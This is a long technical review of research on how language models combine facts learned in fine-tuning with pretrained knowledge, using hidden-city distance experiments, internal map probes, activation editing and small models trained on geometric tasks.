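In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such failures using a small eight-layer model. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities and on 273,600 two-hop questions, which used only 95% of the facts. The remaining 5% appeared in training only as single facts. The table compares ordinary training with a "looped" design, which runs the same four layers twice.

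| Fact that gives the bridge | Fact that gives the answer | Ordinary training | Looped design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in two-hop questions | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Learned only as a single fact | Practised | Improves after longer training | 97% |
| Practised | Learned only as a single fact | Near chance | 97% |
| Learned only as a single fact | Learned only as a single fact | Near chance | 84% |

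The City 50337 case is closest to the second row. The model never saw the city's link to Paris in a two-hop question, but it had plenty of practice using Paris as an intermediate step during pretraining.

The bridge entity became readable around layer 5. At that layer, Zhang and colleagues replaced its activation with one for the same entity from a different fact, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Early in training, the swap usually failed. It began to work for practised facts as the model learned to answer new questions of the first type, and for unpractised facts as the model improved on the second type. So the model needed to represent the bridge in the same way whichever fact led to it. The existing-concept explanation likewise requires the model to represent City 50337 and "Paris" in the same way.

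When the model learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only turned it into an output. A linear map reproduced almost everything the upper layers did. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up a fact about a bridge entity. In the looped design, the second run uses the same layers that learned the single facts, so they can take the bridge entity as a new input.

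This explanation must be incomplete for large pretrained models. OLMo-7b did fairly well when the new fact supplied the answer (the combination in the third row), whereas Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model failed. OLMo can evidently store some new facts in late layers in a form it can retrieve through a bridge entity. Models in both studies could combine a new link with an old fact, which is the case that matters for City 50337.

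Not all models recall facts strictly in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded activations in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B by inserting them into another prompt and reading what the model generated. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, after the first bridge entity (4.1) but before the second (7.4). On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared before every bridge entity except the last. The paper suggests that the model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and selects among them later.

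They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, however. An early answer is also easier to explain when the entities are familiar, because a model can guess a language from the general topic of a question about Tokyo. It has no basis for associating City 50337 with French food until something has connected the code name to France or Paris.

Even a perfect link wouldn't guarantee the right dish. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 609 of the 1,029 two-hop questions (59%) for which it could recall both facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on up to a trillion tokens did poorly even when the prompt supplied the facts. Each question gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year. The best models, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and adding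 500 tokens of other text removed most of that advantage. Some of GPT-3.5's wrong answers about food may therefore reflect general difficulty with two-hop questions rather than a missing link.

### How pretraining prepares a model for new facts

Fine-tuning stores the new link in the weights, but the layers that use the link must be able to process it in its stored form. Feng and colleagues suggest that this compatibility develops during pretraining, when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose it has learned that a person lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that this person speaks Japanese. It can memorise the second statement separately, or learn to retrieve the city and derive the language from it. The second method would also help with facts it learns later.

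If this is right, the order of the training data should matter. Feng and colleagues tested this with made-up relations. They assigned an animal to each city, such as a tiger to Tokyo, so that the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" had the implication "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on both facts and implications, then taught them facts about new people and tested them on the matching implications. Models that had learned the facts first, or the two mixed together, generalised well. Those that had learned the implications first did much worse, although they had learned the training statements equally well.

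In a second test, they tried to move the ability from one model to another. Let W_F be the weights after training on the facts F, and W_F,I the weights after further training on their implications. If the second stage teaches the model how to get from a city to its animal, then W_F,I − W_F should contain that ability. They added this difference to a model trained on other facts F′, in which the same people had different cities:

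W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,I − W_F).

The average rank of the implications that fitted the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, Feng and colleagues added the weight change from training on the original implications alone, and the average rank was 8.38. The implications of the old facts also improved in rank, to 3.30, so the model had partly memorised them as well. They also found the order and grafting effects in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models, though generalisation often depended on the learning rate.

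On this account, a model could answer the food question because pretraining had often required it to infer something about a place it had already identified, so fine-tuning only needs to supply the place. The order effect may also help explain why Mehri and Schütze found some facts "inert", meaning that a model could recite them but didn't generalise from them. If the model saw a fact only after its consequences, training would have done less to teach it how to use that fact.

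*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a result about the matching problem in a simplified setting: a model trained on A → B and B → C can infer A → C only if the training data also contains B → B. This extra example makes the model's representation of B as an answer compatible with its representation of B as a starting point. Ordinary text that mentions Paris in many roles may have a similar effect, but the proof doesn't cover real pretraining data.

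### The reversal curse

Feng and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when prompted with B. If training stores a fact about John Doe as a response to "the mayor of Tokyo", a prompt that contains only "John Doe" doesn't trigger that response.

Models in the Functions task could nevertheless work back from an output to the input, for example from f(x) = 33 to x = 19. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' prior knowledge of inversion and partly to the functions being simpler than an arbitrary relation between two new entities.

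The inverse question only partly reverses what the model learned, because it still contains the name f. The model can go from f to "add 14", as it learned to do in training, and then subtract 14 from 33. Successful inversion is therefore evidence that the model links the name to something like the function itself rather than to stored input-output pairs.

How the models name the function that matches a given definition is harder to explain. If the question lists possible names, the model can recall the function each name refers to and compare it with the definition. If the question doesn't list any, fine-tuning must also have taught the model to get from a function to its name.

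For cities, the equivalent question is "Which city ID stands for Paris?" If a fine-tuned model answered "50337" when that number wasn't in the prompt, its weights would have to contain more than a link from the ID to Paris.

### Predicting well and describing badly

As Evans pointed out, the models were far more reliable at predicting than at describing. In the Mixture of Functions task, for example, they learned the training distribution almost perfectly but had trouble identifying the two functions. This suggests that the models don't use one representation of the hidden entity to answer every question, since a model that did should describe well whenever it predicts well.

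In the online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether a model's predictions would at least agree with its own definition of a function. To check, one of the researchers compared accuracy on inputs outside the training range with the ability to write down the definition, for each fine-tuned model and function. The correlation was about 0.16, so differences in one score account for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

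One model that had learned the function 1.75x predicted well for inputs between −100 and 100. Outside the training range, 82% of its answers were correct, though it went wrong on inputs below that range. Its definitions of the function were much worse. None of the 21 samples the researcher posted was 1.75x, and they included 1.5x, 2x, 3.5x and 15.72x. The model's predictions fitted the true function much better than they fitted its own definitions.

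This counts against the strongest form of the existing-concept explanation, in which fine-tuning fully activates one concept that all later circuits read equally well. A model that had mistaken the function for 3.5x should also have predicted values of 3.5x. Memorised input–output pairs can't explain the difference either, because the model had none outside the training range.

A weaker version could still be true if the link is partial. Fine-tuning corrects errors in the representation that affect predicted numbers, but errors that affect only descriptions don't add to the loss. The representation could then be precise enough for arithmetic but too vague for a definition. The samples offer a little support for this. Eleven were usable formulas, and all of them multiplied x by a constant, as if the model had the right kind of function but the wrong number. But researchers would need to know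 how often the model gives such formulas for its other functions before counting this as evidence.

The way researchers ask for the definition may also hide what the model has learned. Three of the 21 samples were blank and six were only the text Python displays for a function object, so nine gave no definition. A control would define 1.75x in the prompt and then ask the original model the same question. If it still produced blanks and function objects, the question would be the problem.

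Noise in the scores would lower the correlation too. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(ab), where a and b are the shares of each score's variation that aren't noise. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.16, a and b, if equal, would each have to be about a third. That is possible, because errors on unfamiliar inputs may come from bad arithmetic rather than the wrong function. But noise doesn't explain why a model whose predictions follow 1.75x would confidently describe the function as 15.72x.

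Hidden cities allow a cleaner comparison, because each wrong name implies a different set of distances. When GPT-3.5 misidentified Ankara as Istanbul, its predicted distances could have matched either city. If they matched Istanbul, the name and the distances probably came from the same mistaken representation. If they matched Ankara, the model used the correct position to predict distances but failed to use it when naming the city.

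## Does the model compute distances from an internal map or recall them?

Even after linking City 50337 to Paris, the model can only give the city's distance from Lima by recalling it, computing it from the two cities' positions, or approximating it with rules that don't amount to a map.

### The alternatives

To recall the distance between any two of 5,000 cities, a model needs a separate entry for each pair, or 5,000 × 4,999 / 2 = 12,497,500 entries. Because the entries are separate, the model could have the right distance from Paris to Lima and a badly wrong one from Paris to Callao, Lima's port.

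To compute the distances, it needs only a position for each city and one rule, such as the formula for latitudes and longitudes given earlier. The rule is simpler if each position consists of three coordinates measured from the Earth's centre, which makes 15,000 numbers for 5,000 cities. If a straight line through the Earth from one city to the other has length c, the distance over the surface is

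d = 2R·arcsin(c/2R),

where R is 6,371 km, as before. In kilometres, Paris lies at about (4188, 172, 4798) and Lima at (1397, −6072, −1330). The coordinates differ by 2,791, 6,244 and 6,128, so c is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 9,183 km. Dividing by 2R gives 0.721, whose arcsine is 0.805 radians, and multiplying by 2R again gives about 10,250 km.

A language model is well suited to most of this calculation. If p and q are the two positions, then c² = 2R² − 2p·q, and attention heads compute products of the form p·q when they compare queries with keys. The remaining step is a smooth curve that an MLP block can approximate with a few straight segments. A model could therefore compute distances this way, but this doesn't show that any model does.

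The intermediate option is a set of rough rules. For example, a model could divide the inhabited world into patches and store one distance for each pair of patches. If it treated every city as lying at the centre of its patch, round patches with a radius of about 570 km would give a median error of 283 km, the same as GPT-3.5's. Covering all land outside Antarctica would take about 130 such patches, or about 8,400 pairs. The model would also have to store which patch each of the 5,000 cities belongs to, for a total of about 13,400 items. A map would require 15,000 coordinates, so at this level of accuracy it would not need less storage than a good set of rough rules.

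The boundary between rules and maps is also gradual. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, conjecture that models represent places on a mesh with several levels of detail, where each place is a weighted combination of the nearest reference points at each level. A mesh with few points would amount to a set of rough rules, and adding points would gradually turn it into a map.

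The clearest difference is that only a model that computes distances from a map has an internal position for each city. Changing a city's position should change all of its distances together, by amounts that geometry determines.

### Reading a map from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark ran nearly 40,000 place names through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude to the activation at the last token of each name. On places not used in the fitting, the probes explained 88% of the variation in the coordinates for the smallest model and 91% for the largest. Nonlinear probes explained at most two percentage points more. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the linear probes explained no more than 36%.

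The same paper raises a serious objection to this result. A model might represent only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn a latitude for "in France" and another for "in Japan", and put every city in the middle of its country. The map would come from the coordinates used to train the probe rather than from the model.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probes. They scored each city by the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the city's true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would score 0.5, and lower is better. For the largest model, the score rose from 0.071 for ordinary held-out places to 0.164 when whole countries were left out. The probes tended to put an unseen country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak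 evidence for a map, because features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

*There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) used the same places to fit probes in Llama 3 8B for three coordinates, which give each place's position on a globe instead of a flat map. The average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. This excludes roughly 7,000 landmarks whose country the model couldn't name, so the error would probably be higher for the full set.

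Taken at face value, this internal map is too imprecise to explain the accuracy of GPT-3.5's distances. If a model misplaced both cities by an average of 860 km in random directions, its median error in the distance between them would be about 650 km. To match GPT-3.5's median error of 283 km, it would have to misplace them by only about 370 km on average. But the Locations experiment used large cities, which models probably place more accurately than minor landmarks. A linear probe may also read positions less precisely than the model's own later layers do.

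More recently, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. They found that the features for place names formed spatial patterns related to the places' locations. The autoencoder wasn't trained on coordinates, so the geography can't have come from them. But a feature that only meant "in Scotland" would form a spatial pattern too, so the finding doesn't show whether the model has a map or a collection of regions.

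### Do models use these positions?

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, made an early attempt to answer this by editing the positions. In GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they repeatedly adjusted the activation at a city's name so that a probe's reading moved closer to the city's true location, then had the model complete the sentence "… is located in the country of". After 80 adjustments, accuracy had risen by only 0.18 percentage points. When they moved the reading away from the true location instead, accuracy fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model already had about as much spatial information as it could use, so removing it affected accuracy far more than adding to it.

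The large drop could also have happened simply because the edits away from the true location pushed the activation far outside its normal range, which could break the model's answers on any subject. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the error by a fixed proportion, so the edits shrink as they move towards the true location and grow as they move away from it. Over 80 steps away, the error would grow almost fivefold at 2% per step and about 2,000-fold at 10% per step.

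Chen and colleagues' test on Tokyo is more convincing because its effect was specific. They trained a classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then edited an earlier activation so that the probe placed Tokyo at Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. General damage to the activation should not favour South America. However, the shift was too small to change the predicted country. The test also shows only that the encoded position affects what a classifier can read about countries.

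Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. When they set one such neuron in Llama 2 7B to zero, the model's predictions worsened most in descriptions of climate, such as a town's climate classification. Setting another to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences about the tallest volcano or the oldest cities. So the model uses neurons that encode location, at least for climate and continents. Ordinary text rarely states the distance between two cities, so this method would probably miss any role a neuron has in predicting distances.

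*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) is the closest work on stated numbers. Heinzerling and Inui studied six properties, including birth year, population, latitude and longitude. For each, they looked for the directions in a model's activations that best predicted the number the model would state. In Llama 2 13B, a handful of directions predicted most of these numbers well. They then shifted activations along such directions and asked the model for the number again.

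With small edits, the model still correctly gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. With larger edits along the strongest direction, its answer changed to 1929, then 1932, then 1941. The stated population of the German town of Zittau jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. The last two figures are close to the populations of China and the world, so the edit may have steered the model towards familiar figures rather than increasing a quantity smoothly. If distances behave the same way, a small change in position might not affect the answer.

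Even if an edit changed the latitude a model gives for Paris, that would not show that the model uses latitude to compute distances. It could have separate circuits for answering questions about latitude and distance.

*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that described 249 British towns as "near the city of" or as a stated distance "from the city of", which Gemma 2 2B had to complete with a city. The researchers copied activations from the "near" prompt into the distance prompt. This had the strongest effect in the early layers, at the token that ends the number, and the effect was larger for long distances than for short ones. The study didn't edit a city's position, and its preliminary results concern how a model processes a distance it has been given, whereas the Locations experiment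 asks the model to produce one.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) examines relations between objects, such as a cup above a table. After the researchers reduced a Llama 3.2 model's activations to a few dimensions, the vectors for "above" and "right" added up to nearly the vector for "above and right", with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 across four such diagonals. In the full activations the similarity was 0.40, so most of what distinguishes these vectors lies outside those few dimensions. Steering experiments in the paper suggest that the model uses these directions, but relations such as "above" don't require it to compute a distance.

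A brief search found no study that changes a city's coordinates inside a language model and measures the distances it then states. One may exist, but the experiment is simple enough to describe. If a latitude probe has the form w·h + b, the smallest edit that lowers its reading by 10 degrees is

h′ = h − 10w/|w|².

Applying this to Paris would move the city's internal position about 1,110 km south, to the sea near Ibiza. If the model computes distances from that position, its answers should change as follows.

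| City | Distance from Paris | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik | 2,230 km | +1,000 km |
| Tokyo | 9,710 km | +930 km |
| Lima | 10,250 km | −310 km |
| Kinshasa | 6,050 km | −1,060 km |

A general tendency to give larger or smaller numbers can't produce this pattern. Recall could, if the edit made the model treat Paris as Barcelona or Palma and look up that city's distances. Moving the position one degree at a time would help distinguish recall from computation. Computed distances should change gradually, while recalled ones should stay the same for a while and then jump to another city's distances. Rough rules based on patches would also produce jumps, at patch boundaries.

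A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model may not use the direction the probe found. The model might also have retrieved the distance, or the information needed to compute it, before the edited layer.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

Much simpler systems also contain geographic information. In the comments on jacob_drori's post, gabrielrecc suspected that statistics about which place names occur together would give a similar globe, and gwern noted that researchers have long extracted such knowledge from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors learned from the words that appear near each word. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But word embeddings contain geographic information without having any procedure for calculating, so even an excellent map in a model's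 activations wouldn't show that the model computes distances from it.

Another sceptical argument is that a model can predict well without a coherent world model. For example, it can learn which turns usually follow a certain route without representing the fact that two different routes lead to the same junction. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the street map learned by a model trained on taxi journeys in New York City. gwern, commenting on the post, considered this work one of the best demonstrations both of extracting a world model and of showing its flaws. Vafa and colleagues continued the argument in 2025.

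Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, found a similar weakness in a model trained on the shortest routes through an invented city. It could plan routes between places it had never seen connected, but often couldn't recover when forced off its path. How well it recovered depended on the training data. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a continuous and precise representation of the roads.

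Low average error can be misleading for distances too. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on descriptions of places in Los Angeles and London. They then asked several versions of Gemma 4 how far seven spots in Los Angeles were from the city's airport. The spots were 1.3 to 21.3 miles away, in areas without training examples.

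One version received each location as the name of a grid square, which doesn't indicate how close the squares are to each other. It gave nearly the same distance every time, between 10.5 and 14 miles. Another received a continuous encoding of the coordinates, and its answers rose from 2.5 miles for the nearest spot to 24 miles for the farthest. The correlation with the true distances was about 0.9 for the continuous encoding and 0.4 for the grid names. Yet the grid version had the lower average error, 4.7 miles against 5.6, because its nearly constant guesses were close to the middle of the range. Seven examples are far too few to rank the methods, but they show that average error alone can miss whether a model's answers follow changes in location.

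A model could estimate distances accurately by combining rough rules. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic this way, using many heuristics rather than one general method. To add 53 and 44, for example, a model might use one rule that places the answer between 92 and 101 and another that makes its last digit 7, which leaves only 97. For distances, it could combine a rule about western Europe and the Pacific coast of South America with another about the latitudes of the two cities. Each rule would allow a wide range of distances, but together they might leave a fairly narrow one.

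### General methods that models do learn

Other research on the same kind of arithmetic found a more general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models represent numbers partly as angles and add them by rotation. For example, on a dial with ten positions, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding them gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees. This is the position for 5, the last digit of 15. Dials with more positions can give the other digits.

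These two accounts of arithmetic may be compatible. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 7 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but a model that adds by rotation could use the same neuron to read the last digit from the final angle. Likewise, a model with an internal map could have a neuron that responds to distances between Europe and South America. To tell which method the model uses, researchers would have to identify the neuron's inputs.

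The training data can determine whether a model learns a general method. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids, using new names for the squares each time. One model learned to continue random walks, and another learned to find the shortest path between two squares after reading a route that visited every square once. The second model was perfect on its training task but got none right when the route it read had a different length.

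The researchers then erased the activations for all the past directions, such as "north" and "east", at successive layers. For loops of four or more moves, the random-walk model failed when they erased them in the early layers but was always right when they waited until layer 8. By then, it had combined the directions into a position and no longer needed them. The shortest-path model recovered only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, so it still depended on the individual directions throughout.

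Even the random-walk model didn't always use its map. It handled very short walks with a simple rule that favoured reversing the last move. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11 steps, and rose above 96% beyond 30. A language model might likewise use both methods, recalling the distance from Paris to London, which texts often mention, and computing the distance from Paris to a less familiar city.

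When Baumgartner and colleagues fine-tuned the shortest-path model on random walks as well, it handled many more routes but still depended on the directions in the same way. If this also holds for large language models, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances would more likely adapt whatever method it learned in pretraining than give it a new way to calculate them.

For distances, Xia and colleagues' model provides the best evidence that a language model can learn something close to a map. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on distances and directions between 1,024 invented places in a square 100 km wide. After training on 80% of all pairs, its average error on the remaining pairs was 0.11%; after training on 40%, it was 2.63%. Copying the distance stored for the nearest other place would give an error of about 3%, so the 0.11% error requires at least very fine interpolation.

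A nonlinear probe could read each place's coordinates from the trained model to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before training. Distances between activations, measured without a probe, also closely matched distances on the map. However, no reported test changed a position in the model's internal map and checked the stated distances. The training data was also much denser than ordinary text, since even the 40% version had about 210,000 pairs for just over a thousand places. Park's small models, trained from scratch on tasks about city coordinates, also developed map-like representations. Both cases show that training on geometry can produce a map, but they don't show that general pretraining gave GPT-3.5 one good enough to compute distances.

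### Reading the errors in the Locations experiment

A median error of 283 km is too small to come from very rough rules, such as one distance per pair of continents, but a model could achieve it by storing one distance for each pair of 130 patches. More accurate models would provide much stronger evidence, because halving the error requires patches half as wide, and therefore four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs. GPT-4's error of about 180 km would require some 50,000 stored distances, and an error of 50 km would require nearly nine million. A model that accurate would almost certainly have to interpolate or compute from positions, unless it had recalled millions of distances.

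The median also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Recall should make some answers nearly exact and others far off, whereas a map should make most errors moderate. The comparison is harder because GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on noisy distances. If it imitated the noise, its answers would be up to 200 km off even when it had recalled the exact figure.

The errors for a single hidden city could provide further evidence. If the model's internal map places City 50337 about 300 km too far north, the model should overestimate the distance to Kinshasa by nearly 300 km and underestimate the distance to Reykjavik by a similar amount, with smaller errors for cities to the east and west. If the model recalled each distance separately, we would have no reason to expect this pattern.

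Patches could produce the same pattern, because treating Paris as the centre of its patch amounts to misplacing it. Researchers could tell a patch rule from a map by comparing neighbouring cities. Under a simple patch rule, all cities in a patch would have the same distance to Lima, whereas on a map their distances would differ roughly as the real distances do. Both checks use only the model's answers, so they don't require access to its weights.

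An internal map doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5's estimates were worse for cities near the hidden one. By the triangle inequality, misplacing Paris by 300 km changes its distance to any other city, near or far, by at most 300 km. So if the errors were larger in kilometres for nearby cities, and not just as a percentage of the distance, a misplaced Paris can't be the reason. Misplacing the nearby cities could be, but GPT-3.5 should place Brussels and Madrid at least as accurately as large cities on other continents.

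The more likely cause is the lack of short distances in training, which is the explanation Treutlein and colleagues give. A simple control would be to ask the fine-tuned model for the distance from Paris to Brussels, using both real names. An answer far above 260 km would mean that fine-tuning had distorted the model's short distances in general, so the errors for City 50337 would be little evidence of how it represents the hidden city.

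Such a distortion may also leave the order of the answers unchanged. A model that computes distances but exaggerates the short ones should still place Brussels closest to City 50337, then Madrid, then Warsaw. If it gave roughly the same distance for all three, it might be using one figure for the whole region, or it might have learned never to answer below 2,000 km. The test suggested earlier, asking whether City 50337 is closer to Brussels or to Madrid, would distinguish these cases.

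## Can fine-tuning place a new entity where no known one exists?

With Paris, GPT-3.5 could link the code name to a place it already knew. The mid-ocean test proposed earlier removes that option, so a model would have to work from the hidden place's position to answer questions that its training data didn't cover.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a large language model. Park tested very small models and found that success depended on which questions they were trained on. Questions about distances, which make up most of the Locations data, gave the worst results.

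### Learning a map from identifiers

The world in these experiments consists of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each has a random identifier such as `c_4879`, and the models receive only identifiers and answers. For example, `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769` means that two cities are 76.9 degrees apart on a flat map whose axes are longitude and latitude. There are six tasks besides distance: the compass direction from one city to another, the angle at one of three cities, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a figure, whether a city lies inside a figure, and whether two line segments cross.

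Park trained six-layer models from scratch on a million statements per task, then fitted linear probes for the two coordinates. For six of the seven tasks, a model trained on that task alone represented the coordinates almost perfectly. No model learned the seventh, the crossing task, when trained on it alone, but models learned it easily when trained on any other task as well.

In the model trained on angles, nearby cities first formed clusters while the loss barely changed. The clusters then spread out into a map as the loss fell, and the probe began to improve shortly before the model's answers did. The arrangement settled within roughly the first 15% of training, long before accuracy stopped rising.

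Linear probes recovered the cities' coordinates equally well from all three models, but the models arranged the cities very differently. In the directions where the activations varied most, the distance model arranged the cities in threads, the angle model spread them over a surface, and the compass model split them into separate clusters. The probes worked on all three because a linear probe ignores everything in the activation except the coordinates.

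### How similar are two models' maps?

Park compared the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model arranges the same cities relative to one another. Comparing their vectors directly would mean little, because separately trained models don't share axes.

Let X be a matrix with one row for each city, containing the first model's activation for that city. The matrix K = XXᵀ then has one entry for every pair of cities, which measures how similar their activations are. The second model's activations Y give L = YYᵀ in the same way. After centring both matrices, which removes the average activation,

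CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of city-to-city similarities. It equals 1 if one model's arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's.

Two models can have a fairly high CKA even when their representations differ substantially. Suppose one model places four cities at the corners of a square. A second model that stretches the square to twice its width has a CKA of 0.86 with the first. A third that represents only longitude, and so merges the four corners into two points, still has a CKA of 0.71 with the first.

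CKA between models trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, excluding the failed crossing models. Between models trained on two tasks each, it was above 0.84 for every combination, even when the models had no task in common. For models without shared tasks, average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers, where training on a third task added little.

Park relates this to the hypothesis that models become more alike as they learn more tasks, because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Ordinary text also involves many kinds of questions about places, which might push language models towards a common map. But all the models in this comparison had the same architecture, and every task was a calculation with coordinates.

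A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities recognisably like a world map, and this was visible even without a probe. The same model then had to learn about new cities.

### Adding Atlantis

Park invented 100 cities, called Atlantis, and scattered them around a point in the Atlantic at 35° north, 35° west. Adding them changed no existing answer, so the model had nothing to unlearn. Each fine-tuning run used 100,000 statements from one task, all involving at least one Atlantis city. It also used 20,000 old statements to prevent forgetting, and 256 statements without Atlantis cities from each of the seven tasks to keep them all in use.

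The tasks have different units, so the results needed a common scale. For numerical tasks, the score was

log(E₀/E) / log(E₀/E_known),

where E₀ is the error on Atlantis before fine-tuning, E is the error afterwards, and E_known is the original model's error on ordinary cities. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the model handles Atlantis as well as any other city. If the error falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

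The model could use the new cities in all the other tasks to a significant degree after training on angles, but only for distances after training on distances.

The distance data contained enough information to locate the Atlantis cities, since three distances are usually enough to locate a city and each one appeared in at least 1,000 statements on average. Memorised pairs can't easily explain the model's success on distances, because the training statements covered at most a fifth of the more than 500,000 pairs that include an Atlantis city. The model must have learned something about each new city that let it work out most of the city's distances, but it couldn't use this to tell which direction the city lay in.

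This result complicates the mid-ocean test. If a model gave consistent distances to cities absent from training, that would suggest it had placed the code name on a map, but it might use that map only for distances. To show that the new place is on the map the model uses for everything else, researchers would also have to ask questions that aren't about distance.

### Why adding distances made things worse

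Park also fine-tuned the seven-task model on each of the 21 pairs of tasks. A model trained on two tasks was expected to do as well on any third task as the better of the two single-task fine-tunes. Models trained on pairs that included distance consistently did worse than this. Adding correct distances to the training data could therefore make a model worse at other tasks.

A linear probe fitted on 4,000 ordinary cities located the Atlantis cities fairly well in a model fine-tuned on angles and compass directions, but failed completely in one fine-tuned on distances and perimeters. Across all the pairs, errors were nearly ten times as large when the data included distances. A model that learned about Atlantis during its original training placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

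Park calls distance a divergent task, meaning that a model trained only on distance represents the cities differently from models trained on other tasks. The similarity between single-task models' representations, measured by CKA, partly predicted how much fine-tuning on one task would help with another. This is puzzling because the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to use one map for all of them.

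The proposed explanation is that the distance task also uses "hidden spaces", directions in the activations outside the shared map. Suppose a predicted distance changes by 1 unit for each unit of movement along a map direction and by 3 units along a hidden one. Gradient descent moves the activation three times as far in the hidden direction, and each unit there has three times the effect, so nine tenths of the correction comes from the hidden direction. The error may vanish before the city has moved far on the map. A model can therefore use one shared map to answer questions even if training on those questions doesn't update the map.

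Park stresses that the evidence is correlational and doesn't reveal the mechanism. Doubling the model's width, which gave it about four times as many parameters, didn't remove the effect. The case also depends heavily on one divergent task. Perimeter wasn't divergent even though perimeters are sums of distances, so having a length as the answer isn't enough to make a task divergent.

Chance in pretraining may matter too. Yang and Park trained models in the same world on a new task, finding the signed angle between two line segments. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The paper's title attributes how well fine-tuning generalises to a "representation lottery" in pretraining. If adding new cities depends on similar chance, results from one language model may not hold for another.

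### Why did distances work for Paris?

In the Locations experiment, by contrast, training on distances and directions affected answers to other questions. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this.

| Difference | Locations | Atlantis | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model already know a matching place? | Yes | No | No |
| Did training include directions? | Yes, in about half the examples | Only in some fine-tunes | Partly, in small models |
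| How large was the model? | Large language model | Six layers | Only up to about four times the parameters |
| What did earlier training cover? | General text | Seven geometric tasks | No |
| How long was fine-tuning? | Under 800 updates, one pass | About 28,500 updates, 30 passes | No |
| What did the test questions ask for? | Names, countries and food | Other geometric answers | No |

The most natural explanation is that training on distances only works when a matching city exists. If this training can select an existing representation but can't place a new one on the shared map, it would work for Paris and fail for Atlantis. That would support the view that fine-tuning links the code name to an existing concept, rather than giving it a new point.

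Researchers could test this with little compute in the small models by giving a known city a second identifier and fine-tuning on distances from it. If the model could then give compass directions for the second identifier but still not for Atlantis, the existing city would explain the difference. If it failed on both, the failure on Atlantis would need another explanation.

Directions are a less promising explanation. One of the 21 pairs combined distances with compass directions, much like the Locations data, and pairs that included distances generally did worse than expected. But a large model might benefit from directions even if a small one doesn't. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 or its successors on distances alone would show whether the original result depended on the directions.

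Fine-tuning also lasted much longer for Atlantis, which may have given the model more time to learn a separate method for distances. Park could check this by testing copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. If the compass answers improved at first and then got worse, the long training would be part of the cause.

The different test questions make the comparison harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 wasn't tested on the area of a triangle with City 50337 at one corner, so it may have had some of the same weakness. But it did use what it learned from distances to answer questions about names and food, which seems a larger step than answering questions about compass directions. This is hard to explain unless fine-tuning reached something that many of the model's circuits could use.

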